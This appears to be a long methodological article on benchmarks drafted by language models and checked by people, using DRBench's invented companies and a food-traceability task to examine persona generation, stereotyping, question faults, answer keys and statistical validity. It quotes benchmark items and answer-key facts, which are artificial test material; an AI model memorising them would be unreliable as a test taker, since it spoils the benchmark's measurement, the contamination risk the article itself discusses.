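# Writing benchmarks with language models and checking them by hand: how the pipelines work and when the scores can be trusted

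## What a machine-drafted benchmark is and what its scores are meant to show

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run several AI systems on the same tasks and compare the scores to draw conclusions about what the systems can do. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A program compares the system's short answer to each problem with a stored answer, and the percentage of matches serves as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, which usually can't be measured directly.

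The stored answers form the answer key. For arithmetic, the key is a list of numbers. For an open task, such as writing a research report for a manager, it is a list of statements that a good report should contain. A simple text comparison doesn't work for open tasks because a report can state the same fact in many ways, so benchmark builders use an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether the answer matches the key. Human grading is slow and expensive, which *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) gives as a main reason for the growing interest in LLM judges.

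In a machine-drafted benchmark, a language model called the generator writes the tasks, the answer key and often the documents that contain the answers. People then accept, edit or reject the drafts. *DRBench* (2025), built by the business-software company ServiceNow with several Canadian universities, is a benchmark of this kind for research tasks inside companies. Language models can serve as the generator, the system under test and the judge, and sometimes the same model fills more than one of these roles.

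### Why builders let a model write the test

The plainest reason to generate data for workplace tasks is that an agent answering questions about a company has to read its email, sales records and chat, which companies do not publish. In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) find the public substitutes poor, because vendors' demonstration accounts hold only a handful of records, and hand-made test sets cover one or two systems and go stale. They work for Eon, which hosts a generator of synthetic companies, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But researchers elsewhere have also lacked access to real data. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of enterprise chatbots, privacy and security policies barred the researchers from other people's accounts, so they invented a firm of about 1,000 employees, with some 10,000 emails, files, calendar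 events and chat messages.

Cost is the next reason. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, write that tests designed with help from domain experts can be very good but take time and money, while synthetic ones scale easily but are often unrealistic, redundant or off the subject. Synthetic tests are much cheaper. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report half a cent and about 23 seconds for each multiple-choice question. DRBench's tasks are far bigger, with around ten documents each. Drafting one and running an agent on it costs $1.50 to $3.50, according to the paper, though the token counts and prices printed beside that figure give at most $1.65. None of these figures includes the cost of human work. When Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been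 Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had a model rewrite two reading-comprehension tests, the drafts cost a fraction of the original crowdsourcing, but getting usable ones took several rounds of rewriting the prompts and checking the output by hand.

Tests also become less useful with age. As models improve, their scores bunch near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. Yuan and colleagues propose addressing this with a generator whose difficulty can be adjusted. Published tests also leak into training data, so a model may have been trained on the questions. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith, and they note that scores dropped when researchers tested models on new problems similar to those in GSM8K. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the response, which is to make synthetic test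 cases for a single use. They lose this advantage if they are reused after publication. DRBench's tasks and files, for example, are public, so a model trained after their release may have been trained on them.

### From model-written questions to invented companies

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which language models wrote questions for testing the behaviour of other models. According to Yuan and colleagues, the generators of the next few years mostly extended existing benchmarks or suited one type of task; their own 2025 generator needs only a description of what to test. Benchmarks for workplace agents developed separately. Researchers built the early ones, such as WorkArena and TheAgentCompany, by hand, and Gruenbaum and colleagues think this limited their size and realism. DRBench combined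 the two lines of work in 2025. Several larger efforts followed in 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets its tasks in five fictional organisations, including a bank and a hotel chain. It reproduces the relations between records in a private collection but includes no real customers. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) draws on the generator that Gruenbaum and colleagues describe, which uses seeded random numbers and text templates. Some of the benchmark's questions cannot be answered from the data. *SynthCorp* (2026) simulates whole company databases and compares some of them with real ones.

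### DRBench and one of its tasks

DRBench has 100 tasks, set in three invented companies: the supermarket chain Lee's Market, the virtual healthcare provider MediConn Solutions and the electric-car maker Elexion Automotive. Its answer keys hold 1,093 supporting facts, the statements that the reports should contain. (The paper's own word is "insights".) Public supporting facts come from the web and private ones are invented. A language model drafts and human annotators review in five stages:

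1. **Company and persona:** a profile of the firm, and an employee who needs the research.
2. **Public source:** one web page, which the annotators choose, and the facts that the model extracts from it.
3. **Research question:** an open question that the page answers only in part.
4. **Private facts and distractors:** invented company figures that help to answer the question, and plausible ones that do not.
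5. **Documents:** the PDFs, spreadsheets, slides, emails and chats that carry those figures among filler.

The paper's main text names models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family as the generator, but an appendix on costs says that OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the generation.

One task, on food traceability, is about Lee's Market, a company with yearly revenue of $500 to $600 million and customers in Asian communities. The persona is John Doe, a regulatory affairs manager. The web page is an article from the trade publication Grocery Dive on FSMA 204, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that requires grocers to track lot codes and other data for high-risk foods. The generator took three public facts from the article: grocers are working to comply by January 2026; tracking by lot lets them discount food before it expires; and regional chains such as Lunds & Byerlys and Raley's expect better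 traceability to raise customer trust. The research question is how Lee's Market can use the rule to improve food safety and customer trust.

Three invented facts about the company come next. Lee's Market tracks 250 high-risk products, which affect 30% of its inventory. It cut food waste by 8% in the second quarter of 2024 and saved $1.2 million. Finally, 85% of its high-risk food suppliers comply with the rule, "totaling 270 vendors". There are also seven distractors. In the paper's printed examples, the waste figure is in a PDF on regulatory compliance and the supplier figure is in an email in the Sent folder.

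The agent under test receives the question and details about the persona and the company. It searches the company's applications and the web, then writes a report that lists statements with their sources. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, reported that an 8% reduction in food waste had saved Lee's Market $1.2 million, and the judge counted the fact as found.

Recall is the share of the supporting facts that the judge finds in the report, with a strict yes or no for each fact. Only the first *k* statements count, where *k* is the number of supporting facts plus five. This task has six supporting facts, so the first eleven statements count. The limit exists because early agents reached nearly 100% by copying out whole documents. DRBench scores distractors, citations and writing quality separately. Over three runs in 2025, GPT-5 without a planning step averaged a recall of 0.22 on the Lee's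 Market task, or between one and two of the six facts.

### From a score to a claim

A recall of 0.22 describes only three reports, so concluding from it that "GPT-5 was weak at compliance research" requires an argument. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's point that researchers validate the inferences from a test, not the test itself. One benchmark can therefore be valid for a modest claim and invalid for an ambitious one. For example, DRBench's scores might well show which agents find planted figures in company files, but provide little evidence about which agent could do an analyst's job. Educational testing has methods for making such arguments explicit. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) credits Michael Kane's validity framework and a method called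 evidence-centered design with the logic that connects a claim to its evidence through a warrant.

For a machine-drafted benchmark, the argument has to show that each item is correct, that it tests the intended ability, that the score carries over to real work, and that the comparison between models is fair. Strength on one of these points cannot make up for weakness on another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about evidence for regulators, and warns against averaging everything into a single figure that hides a serious weakness.

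Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also ends before most of the enterprise benchmarks appeared.

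Yuan and colleagues call an item faithful if its question is well defined and its stored answer is right. Private facts can't be checked against outside sources, so for them correctness means being clear and agreeing with the documents. The supplier fact is unclear because 270 could be the number of compliant suppliers or of all high-risk suppliers, and an agent that picks the wrong reading could lose the point. Public facts can be out of date. The answer key gives January 2026 as the deadline for FSMA 204, but in March 2025, before DRBench came out, the FDA announced a 30-month extension, to July 2028. An agent that reports the correct date could therefore lose the point.

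A correct item can still test the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues therefore advise builders to control for side tasks that affect the score. In DRBench, one such task is navigating office software. When the researchers gave their agent the files directly, its recall rose from 22.6% to 31.0% with DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 36.5% to 38.9% with GPT-5. Part of the original gap between the two models therefore came from how well they navigated the software, which may not be part of the ability a reader has in mind.

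In DRBench's comparison of nine models, none recovered a single public fact. DRBench attributes this to the agents, which on the Lee's Market task searched for phrases like "food safety best practices" but never for FSMA 204 itself. That probably explains much of the result. The answer key also suggests another explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. All three public facts come from one trade article. An agent that used the FDA's own pages and explained the rule well would have no reason to mention what Lunds & Byerlys thinks of it, and would get no credit on that point. Zero recall can therefore mean either poor research or good research from other sources.

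Of the questions about a benchmark's scores, whether they carry over to real work has the least evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Realism can be partly measured. The SynthCorp paper compares its simulated bank, column by column, with a dataset of about a million transactions from a real Czech bank. A close match shows that the data look right, but not that agents which do well on them also do well in a bank. More realistic data may not be enough. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them, and attributes the failure to what the evaluations measure rather than to how closely their tasks resemble real ones.

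Comparing models fairly depends partly on statistics. In the Lee's Market task, a single fact changes recall by about 17 points. GPT-5 averaged 0.22 and GPT-4o averaged 0.11, each with a standard error of 0.06, so this task alone is not enough to distinguish them. The full set of 100 tasks can distinguish them much better. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

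What a score shows also depends on who wrote and marked the test. DRBench tested GPT-4o among other models, used it as the judge and, by one of the paper's two accounts, also used it as the generator. To check the judge, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-405B on a subset of 15 tasks. Recall fell by less than one point for all five models they compared, and the order of the models did not change. Swapping the judge cannot reveal an advantage that a model gets from having drafted the tasks. Testing for that would require swapping the generator.

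## Drafting the company and the persona

The pipeline begins with a company and an employee because the generator needs a setting before it can draft a research question. *DRBench* prints the short prompts for both. The company prompt has slots for a name, an industry, a size, a business domain such as compliance or cybersecurity, and some facts from the web. It instructs the model to generate "a realistic company structure" focused on the domain, and its ending repeats the request for realism. The model returns a profile covering the company's industry, key products, market position and competitors.

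The persona prompt has fewer slots: the number of personas, the company's name, its industry and the domain. It calls for realistic, "diverse employee personas" whose responsibilities suit their roles. The only kind of diversity it specifies is seniority, from junior to executive. One of the resulting personas is John Doe, the regulatory affairs manager at Lee's Market. Later prompts use each persona's name, role, department and responsibilities.

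The persona prompt contains the company's name and industry but not its profile, so it doesn't require the employee to fit a supermarket chain of a particular size with customers in Asian communities. The company prompt has a slot for facts from the web, although the paper places the search for web pages in the next stage. If the builders filled that slot, the model shaped the company around the article that the question would later draw on, which could make the company fit its research question suspiciously well. Both points are inferences from the printed templates.

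Human experts then refine the drafts. Three annotators check that the content is realistic and plausible, but the description of this stage gives no other criteria and no count of the profiles they changed or rejected. The annotators therefore apply much the same standard as the prompts, and they apply it to each profile separately. This check would catch a supermarket that sells aircraft parts, but it would miss a tenth regulatory manager who closely resembles the other nine, because each of them is realistic. Some newer generators constrain the company more tightly by building it from linked records whose figures must agree.

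### Starting from real occupations

A list of real jobs gives the generator a firmer basis for personas. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt Does Not Fit All*, built personas for testing software that extracts information from workplace documents. They started with O*NET, a public US database of the titles, tasks and tools of about 1,000 occupations. They kept eight broad groups, including management, engineering and law, which gave them 412 roles.

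OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then expanded these descriptions into 400 candidate personas. Each has a role description, a mix of document types the person handles, and three to six preferences about which information is useful. For example, a persona might prefer tasks with explicit owners and deadlines over general status updates. The prompt requires preferences to be "actionable and falsifiable".

The researchers then used three filters to reduce the set to 292 personas. First, they compared the personas' texts numerically and merged those that were nearly identical, which removed 47. Next, a language model scored each persona's internal coherence from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped 38 that scored below 4. Finally, they removed 23 that had fewer than three usable preferences.

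Nearly 12% of the candidates were near-duplicates, even though the generator had started from hundreds of different occupations. This suggests that a generator starting from only an industry and a domain would probably repeat itself more. The coherence filter missed some contradictions. In a sample of the personas on which their own method failed, Li and colleagues attributed 43% of the failures to conflicting preferences. One "Senior PM", for example, wanted both brief bullet points and rich contextual notes.

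The evidence that the personas were validated against real professionals is less direct than the paper suggests. Five PhD students in computer science and linguistics rated 100 profiles, half of them synthetic, without knowing which were which. The synthetic profiles averaged 4.72 out of 5 and the comparison profiles 4.75, and no single rating differed by more than 0.06. The paper calls the comparison profiles real and "LinkedIn-derived", but it also explains that they were structured versions of public occupation descriptions and generic role summaries, so the students were comparing one kind of generic description with another. Almost every average was above 4.6, which left little room for a difference to show. The students rated consistency, technical depth, format and language, none of which covers whether real patent lawyers want what the patent-lawyer persona wants.

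In a different study, twenty professionals each compared ten pairs of extractions for their own role. Each pair had one extraction from a fixed prompt and one from a prompt that the researchers' method had adapted to the role. The adapted prompt won 71% of the 200 comparisons and lost 19%. This is indirect evidence for the personas, because a method trained on badly wrong preferences would be unlikely to please real people. But the adapted prompts may have won partly because they were better in general.

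### Typical characters and stereotypes

Language models tend to produce typical people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, cite earlier arguments that prompts specifying a single attribute produce only a few generic personas. A similarity filter like the one Li and colleagues used removes nearly identical texts, but it can easily miss two personas with the same concerns if their job titles and wording differ. A benchmark built from such personas has fewer distinct tasks than the number of personas suggests.

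Stereotyping is a related risk, and researchers have measured it in surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic details of real respondents and asked the models to answer as those people. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and the World Values Survey, from which they used 63 countries. For each question they calculated how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explains, first among the real respondents and then among the simulated ones. They call the difference the stereotyping index:

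index = (share explained in the model's answers) − (share explained in people's answers)

A positive index means the model treats the attribute as more decisive than it is. The median index was positive for every model in both surveys. In one extreme case, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans and up to 67% among simulated ones. In the settings that produced usable output, the median excess was between about 3 and 14 percentage points. Larger models were no better than the smallest one, which had 8 billion parameters.

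Such errors change decisions. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated the gaps between demographic groups two- to fourfold, and that a marketing team relying on the simulated answers would target the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

However, one study found that models did not, on average, exaggerate the effect of a person's role, the attribute that matters most in workplace tasks. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models fill in questionnaires about work on behalf of real Lithuanian employees, from a sample of 263. They then changed one field of the employee's profile and kept the rest. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, while the real groups differed by 0.46. For education the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06. The human sample was too small to measure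 most group differences precisely. The simulated employees were also unrealistic in other ways. Each one's answers varied less than a real person's, and a simple classifier could tell simulated questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly.

How well the survey results apply to task personas depends on what the persona does in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to demographic prompts in surveys and leave open whether it holds for richer personas. Li and colleagues' benchmark is fairly close to a survey, because a language model plays the employee and chooses which extracted items the employee would revise or delete. If those choices reflect a stereotype, such as financial analysts caring only about budgets, a system can score well by reproducing it. In DRBench, John Doe's job title and responsibilities guide the model that writes the question, but he never expresses an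 opinion. A stereotype would show up there as a narrow range of questions, with regulatory managers asking only about regulations, and the survey results don't measure that effect. A builder could measure it by changing one field of a persona, drafting the question again and asking reviewers whether the resulting change makes sense.

### Testing whether the persona matters

A persona can be realistic and free of stereotypes and still make no difference to the score. DRBench describes its tasks as grounded in personas, but the judge's prompts for recall, citations and distractors don't include the persona. Only the prompt for report quality does, and "persona consistency" is one of the six ratings that DRBench averages there.

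Persona consistency has little effect on the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of four scores. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 93.4 for report quality and 63.8 overall. If its persona-consistency rating had been four points lower on the ten-point scale, its report quality would have fallen to 86.7 and its overall score to 63.0. An agent could therefore ignore John Doe entirely and lose less than a point overall. Its recall might not change, because the answer key contains the same six facts whichever persona is asking.

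Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) screen for this problem in *AgentPersonaBench*, which tests whether an agent acts in line with a persona. They decide whether to admit each candidate task by asking, "can an agent pass this task without conditioning on the assigned persona?" Each task starts from a trait, such as being vegan, and a contrasting value that would lead to a different choice. They place the trait in a full profile with hundreds of other attributes, then write an everyday errand, such as ordering dinner, that doesn't mention the trait. In about four-fifths of the checks, a program decides from the agent's actions whether the agent kept to the trait.

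Candidates go through an automated audit and then human review. The audit searches everything the agent can see for the name of the trait or hints about the right choice. It also calculates how often simple guessing rules, such as always choosing the first option, would succeed. In the vegan questionnaire, each of three questions offers two plant-based dishes and two with meat, so an agent choosing at random passes with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. Reviewers look for shortcuts that a program would miss. For example, if the plant-based dishes were also the cheapest, an agent that chose by price would pass.

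Fourteen reviewers checked 3,882 candidate tasks and returned 1,957 of them for revision at least once. The released benchmark has 2,460 tasks. Of the 20 model configurations that Huang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the most tasks (84.7%), while DeepSeek-V4 Flash passed 50.5%. Whether GPT-6 Astra passed a scenario often depended on the medium. On a matched set of 140 scenarios, it passed between 80.0% and 89.3% in each of four media (a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application), but only 64.3% in all four.

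As Huang and colleagues describe the audit, neither stage runs a real model with the persona deleted. This leaves a gap, because guessing rules don't capture models' default choices. A model with no persona might well choose a healthy meal or a cautious investment, and so pass a task about a health-conscious or cautious person. Traits related to health, values and risk were among those that models kept to most reliably. That may reflect good role-play or the models' defaults, and only a run without the persona could separate the two.

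Li and colleagues came closer to such a run. They replaced all their personas with one generic analyst and kept the documents and everything else the same. The success rate rose from 74.6% to 91.5% for their method and from 57.6% to 90.0% for a simpler version. The personas in that benchmark clearly affect the task, because satisfying many different users is much harder than satisfying one.

The equivalent test for a research benchmark takes little work. A builder runs the same agent on the same questions with the correct persona, with no persona, and with a persona from another department. If recall stays the same, the persona may still have helped the generator write varied questions, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent can adapt its research to the person who asked.

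### How many companies a benchmark needs

DRBench's 100 tasks are set at three companies. Tasks from the same company share a company profile and often overlap in subject. For example, two of the Lee's Market tasks are about improving employees' cybersecurity training, and the same manager, Jason Wong, appears in both. An agent that does well on one will probably do well on the other, so the second task adds less information than a task from an unrelated company would.

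Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose that there are *n* tasks, with *m* in each company, and that a model's scores on the tasks have variance σ². Let *r* be the correlation between scores on two tasks from the same company. Each task then contributes its own variance plus a covariance of *r*σ² with each of the *m* − 1 other tasks from its company. The variance of the average score is

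(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be for independent tasks. DRBench gives no figure for *r*, so this calculation assumes 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between companies. With 33.3 tasks per company, the design effect is 1 + 32.3 × 0.1, or about 4.2. The 100 tasks therefore provide as much information about the average score as about 24 independent ones (100 / 4.2).

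| Tasks | Companies | Design effect at *r* = 0.1 | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 34.2 | 29 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.4 | 71 |

Writing 900 more tasks for the same three companies would add almost no information, whereas spreading the original 100 over 20 companies would triple the number of independent tasks they are equivalent to. These results depend on *r*. With three companies, the 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 76 independent ones if *r* were 0.01, but only about nine if it were 0.3.

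The effect on error bars is large. DRBench reports separate results for five tasks at Lee's Market, and GPT-5's recall on them had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the full set varies by a similar amount, an average recall of 36.5% over 100 independent tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. A design effect of 4.2 doubles that to about 5 points. This is still too narrow, because three companies are too few to estimate the variation between companies reliably. The usual small-sample correction widens the margin to about 11 points.

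DRBench's published standard errors don't include any of this. They come from running the same tasks three times, so they measure how much an agent's score changes between runs and would be about the same size if every task were about Lee's Market.

Comparisons between models are less affected. If every model has more trouble searching one company's files, that difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's on the same tasks. The relevant correlation is then between these differences, and it is probably smaller. Some correlation remains if one model is especially good at, say, healthcare.

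Huang and colleagues deal with the same problem for personas. Their 140 matched scenarios use only 44 personas, so they calculate their intervals by resampling whole personas instead of single scenarios. This works with 44 personas but not with three companies, because drawing three companies at random with replacement can produce only ten different combinations.

Even with wider error bars, the results may not generalize to "enterprises", because the formula treats the companies as a random sample from some population, and Lee's Market, MediConn Solutions and Elexion Automotive were not sampled from one. Each company is also the only one representing its industry, so if agents score lower on the healthcare tasks, the cause could be the industry or something specific to MediConn. Adding companies helps only if they really differ, and a generator that repeats its personas may repeat its companies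 too. Builders could treat companies as Li and colleagues treated jobs, by starting from official lists of industries and size classes, removing the near-duplicates and publishing the counts.

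## Drafting the research question and choosing public sources

A research task combines a question, the evidence that answers it and a person who wants the answer. Builders usually choose one of these first and fit the others to it. The order affects how natural the questions sound and how complete the answer key can be.

### Starting from a source, a question or a person

*DRBench* chooses the source before drafting the question. Its builders search for web pages on the task's business domain and accept only dated pages from journals and industry-report sites. Annotators choose one page, the generator extracts three facts from it, and reviewers filter the facts. The generator then uses the filtered facts, the persona, the company and the domain to propose three questions of at most 15 words each. Reviewers select one question, edit it and make sure that the page at least partly answers it.

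The main advantage of this order is that the evidence is known to exist. A reviewer can check every public fact against a page that is already open, instead of researching the question from scratch. One page can also serve several tasks, so the choice of page matters. The paper lists 27 source pages for 100 tasks, so if the list is complete, each page supplies the public facts for nearly four tasks on average. The list includes a post on the blogging site Medium and a page on IT service management from Topdesk, which sells software for it.

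*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERB, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce that tests how well a system finds information inside a fictional software firm. Domain experts began by writing 41 question templates by hand, such as "What features for {product} were discussed but not implemented?" For each template, they set out the reasoning that leads to an answer. To answer the example, a system has to collect the proposed features from chats and meetings, match them to code changes and report the ones without a match.

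Language models then simulated the firm's work, following workflows that the researchers had designed to produce the evidence, and generated 39,190 messages, transcripts, documents and other items. Each workflow records which items are relevant to which question, so the builders could assemble the answers in small steps instead of trusting a model to read everything and answer correctly. The templates yielded 815 answerable questions and 699 unanswerable ones. To make an unanswerable question, the builders paired a template with a workflow that lacks the evidence, for example by asking for demonstrations of competitors' products in a project where nobody had discussed competitors.

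Starting from the question keeps it close to what employees ask, because no document has influenced the wording. But the builder then has to create the evidence, which is possible for a colleague's email about a draft but not for a federal regulation that an agent has to find on the web. HERB avoids this problem by limiting its questions to company information. Most of them also have short answers, such as an employee's ID or a customer's name, and Choubey and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from open-ended research. For an open question about the outside world, a builder who starts from the question has to pay an expert to research the answer.

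In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with invented personas. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini creates five in each of ten domains, from transport to health, and drafts four tasks for each of the 50. The prompt specifies tasks of 10 to 50 words that need several rounds of web search and have a clear deliverable, with an explicit time limit in 70% of them. A model then writes scoring criteria for each task, and a fact-checking agent looks up the report's claims on the web, without a preselected source page or an answer key. Starting with personas makes it easy to produce varied tasks, but nothing guarantees that each task needs research.

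Two filters address that problem and reduce the 200 candidates to 155. In the first, a model judges whether a task suits the persona and needs recent information, several sources and in-depth investigation. The task stays if the model's confidence is above 0.7. In the second, a model answers the task without search tools, and a separate evaluator scores the answer for qualities such as accuracy, depth and timeliness. The filter drops tasks that get a good answer, because a system could do well on them without research. GPT-5-mini fills all these roles, so the second filter removes only tasks that GPT-5-mini can answer from memory. A larger or newer model may know more, so a builder should repeat the filter with the strongest model under test.

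Seven experts with PhDs then independently judged the 155 remaining tasks. Of these, 80% had approval from at least four experts, but only 9% had approval from all seven. The published distribution implies that the average expert approved about 70%. The experts did not see the 45 tasks that the filters rejected, so their judgments can't show whether those tasks were worse than the rest. The researchers used the experts' rankings to select the 100 tasks in the final benchmark.

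A company with many users can begin with their real requests, which few other benchmark builders have. *DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, drew on 1,000 requests that users had made to its research product, choosing ones where the users seemed unhappy with the answer. A language model removed personal details and then broadened the requests, so the tasks are still partly machine-drafted. For instance, a request about executive pay at Google became one about executive pay at Google, Meta and Apple.

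### Common faults in the questions

When builders write a question after choosing its answer, the question often describes the answer. Choubey and colleagues give an example from an earlier benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, that only someone who already had the three source articles would ask. The question is which platform is at the center of discussions, in three named publications, of AI voice copying, "reaction" content and the apps young people use overnight.

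DRBench's questions sound more natural, but the influence of the source is still visible. The Lee's Market question is how the traceability rule can improve food safety and customer trust, two themes of the chosen article. A regulatory affairs manager might be more likely to ask what the rule requires and by when, though this is a guess. The published check of the questions would not reveal this problem. Five experts rated the first 15 tasks on whether the question was grounded in the web page, suited the company and matched the supporting facts, and 72 of their 75 votes were favorable. But a question can meet two of those three criteria by fitting its source closely. A reviewer who had seen only the persona and the question could better judge whether anyone would ask it.

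Of the 15 questions in the paper's main table of tasks, ten begin with "How can" and six use the verb "leverage". One has 33 words, more than twice the prompt's limit, so either reviewers lengthened it or the model ignored the limit. Either way, the similar openings remained. They matter because a question of the form "How can we leverage X to improve Y?" always calls for recommendations on adopting X. None of the 15 requires the agent to choose between two named options, which is a common reason for commissioning research.

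Templates cause a similar problem. HERB has about 20 answerable questions for each template, and a system that can answer one can probably answer many of the others. The statistical correction for tasks that share a company also applies to tasks that share a template. In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately vary the wording, writing each of their 500 tasks as a detailed question, a short everyday question and a report title. All three forms share one list of scoring points, so they can measure the effect of the wording.

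The hardest fault to fix is a question so broad that no fixed list of answers can be complete. One DRBench question asks about new trends in grocery retail and what Lee's Market should do to stay competitive. The builders invented the company's files, so they can say which private facts are relevant. They can't do this for grocery trends on the web, because two good analysts might report entirely different trends. DRBench acknowledges that its answer key may be missing relevant facts, which is one reason it lets reports include five extra statements that neither raise nor lower the score.

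Wang, Chen and colleagues write that a task that is too broad has no boundary, while one that is too narrow "collapses into a checklist". They try to avoid both problems by developing the question and its scoring points together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 researches a simple factual question, organizes the findings into a graph of research steps with points to check, and uses leftover findings to write a harder question. The process repeats until the graph has stayed the same for two rounds in a row. On average, a task takes 14 rounds and ends with about 105 points.

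This ties the list closely to the detailed form of the question, although the list may lack points that GPT-5.5 didn't find. The list probably fits the short form less well, because that form keeps the same 105 points but leaves out the aspects that the detailed question names. A report could therefore answer the short question well and still miss many of those points.

To avoid overly broad tasks, *DRACO* keeps a task only if its scope is bounded and a language model predicts that several experts would agree on what a good answer looks like. A builder could test that prediction on a sample of tasks by having two experts separately list the essential facts and counting how many appear on both lists.

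### Why every model scored zero on the public facts

The nine models in DRBench's comparison found between 18% and 60% of the private facts but none of the public ones. This may be partly because the benchmark pairs broad questions with narrow answer keys.

The zeros probably rest on less evidence than the results table suggests. Its caption refers to the full benchmark, but eight of the nine recall figures for private facts are multiples of 1/72, to the three decimals printed. GPT-5's 0.597, for example, is 43/72. The first five tasks have 36 private facts in total, so two runs of those tasks would give 72 judgments. The models' scores on those five tasks, which the paper prints separately, are also close to the figures in the table. If the table covers only those tasks, the zeros concern just 15 public facts, three per task. A model that finds 18% of such facts on average would miss all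 15 about one time in twenty. Bad luck is still unlikely to explain the result for nine models, but 15 facts are too few to support conclusions about the whole web.

DRBench attributes the failure to weak search, because the agents never looked up FSMA 204, and adds that the company's documents don't mention the rule. But the agents already had the right search term, since the question names the rule, and so does one of the paper's examples of a planted fact, the email about compliant suppliers.

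The agent's design may be partly responsible for the zeros, since all nine models ran inside the same agent. Its prompts give searches of company files a priority between 0.7 and 1.0, and web searches one between 0.4 and 0.7. They also instruct it to base the report mainly on internal documents and to put numbers first. The judge reads only the first statements of the report, up to the limit, so public facts that come late may never count. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the zeros reflect the agent's design more than the models' abilities.

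The items or their scoring could also be at fault. In the Lee's Market task, the private facts have 12 to 15 words each, while the public ones have more than 40 and combine several claims. The judge is instructed to be strict, reject partial matches and compare each fact with a single statement from the report. An agent that gives the deadline in one statement and the lot-code requirement in another therefore gets no credit for either. DRBench checked that its judge accepts paraphrases, but its printed example is one of the short private facts.

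A third possible cause is an answer key that is too specific. In a task on how personalization can increase retail sales, GPT-5 cited external sources for the claim that personalization at the checkout can raise revenue by 5% to 15%. It also reported that grocers with data-driven loyalty campaigns had increased sales by an average of 3.8%. The key, however, contains figures from one article by the consulting firm BCG, such as an estimated $570 billion in additional sales, and the question does not mention BCG. GPT-5 scored zero despite reporting relevant public evidence, so weak search cannot be the whole explanation.

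For example, suppose the web offers 100 equally good findings on a question, the answer key contains three of them, and a report has room for eight. A report that picks its eight at random misses all three with probability (92 × 91 × 90) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 78%, so even an excellent researcher would usually score zero.

Two experiments would separate the three causes. In the first, the builder gives the agent the source page along with the question. In the second, human experts research the question on the web without seeing the page, and the same judge scores their reports.

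| Cause of the zeros | Agent with the source page | Experts without the source page |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | Recall rises | They find the facts in the key |
| Faulty item or scoring | Recall stays near zero | They contradict the facts, or state them and get no credit |
| Key too specific | Recall rises | They answer well using other facts |

If there is more than one cause, the results will be mixed, and the builder will have to go through the facts one by one. Splitting the long public facts into separate claims and rescoring the existing reports would take less work as a first step, since it requires no new runs. It would also show how much credit the reports lose because of strict matching.

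In 2025, Choubey and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the first one. On HERB, the best agent that had to search for its evidence averaged 32.96 out of 100, while the best model given all the material about the relevant product averaged 76.55. Search therefore seems to account for much of the lost score on that benchmark. DRBench also compares giving agents the company's files with making them search for those files, but this comparison can't be used to answer the same question because the files didn't include the public pages.

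### How a timeless fact goes out of date

Public facts in DRBench can become outdated, although the paper calls them "time-invariant" because they come from dated pages whose content should not change. A claim can stop being true while the page stays the same, as with the January 2026 deadline for FSMA 204 in the Lee's Market answer key.

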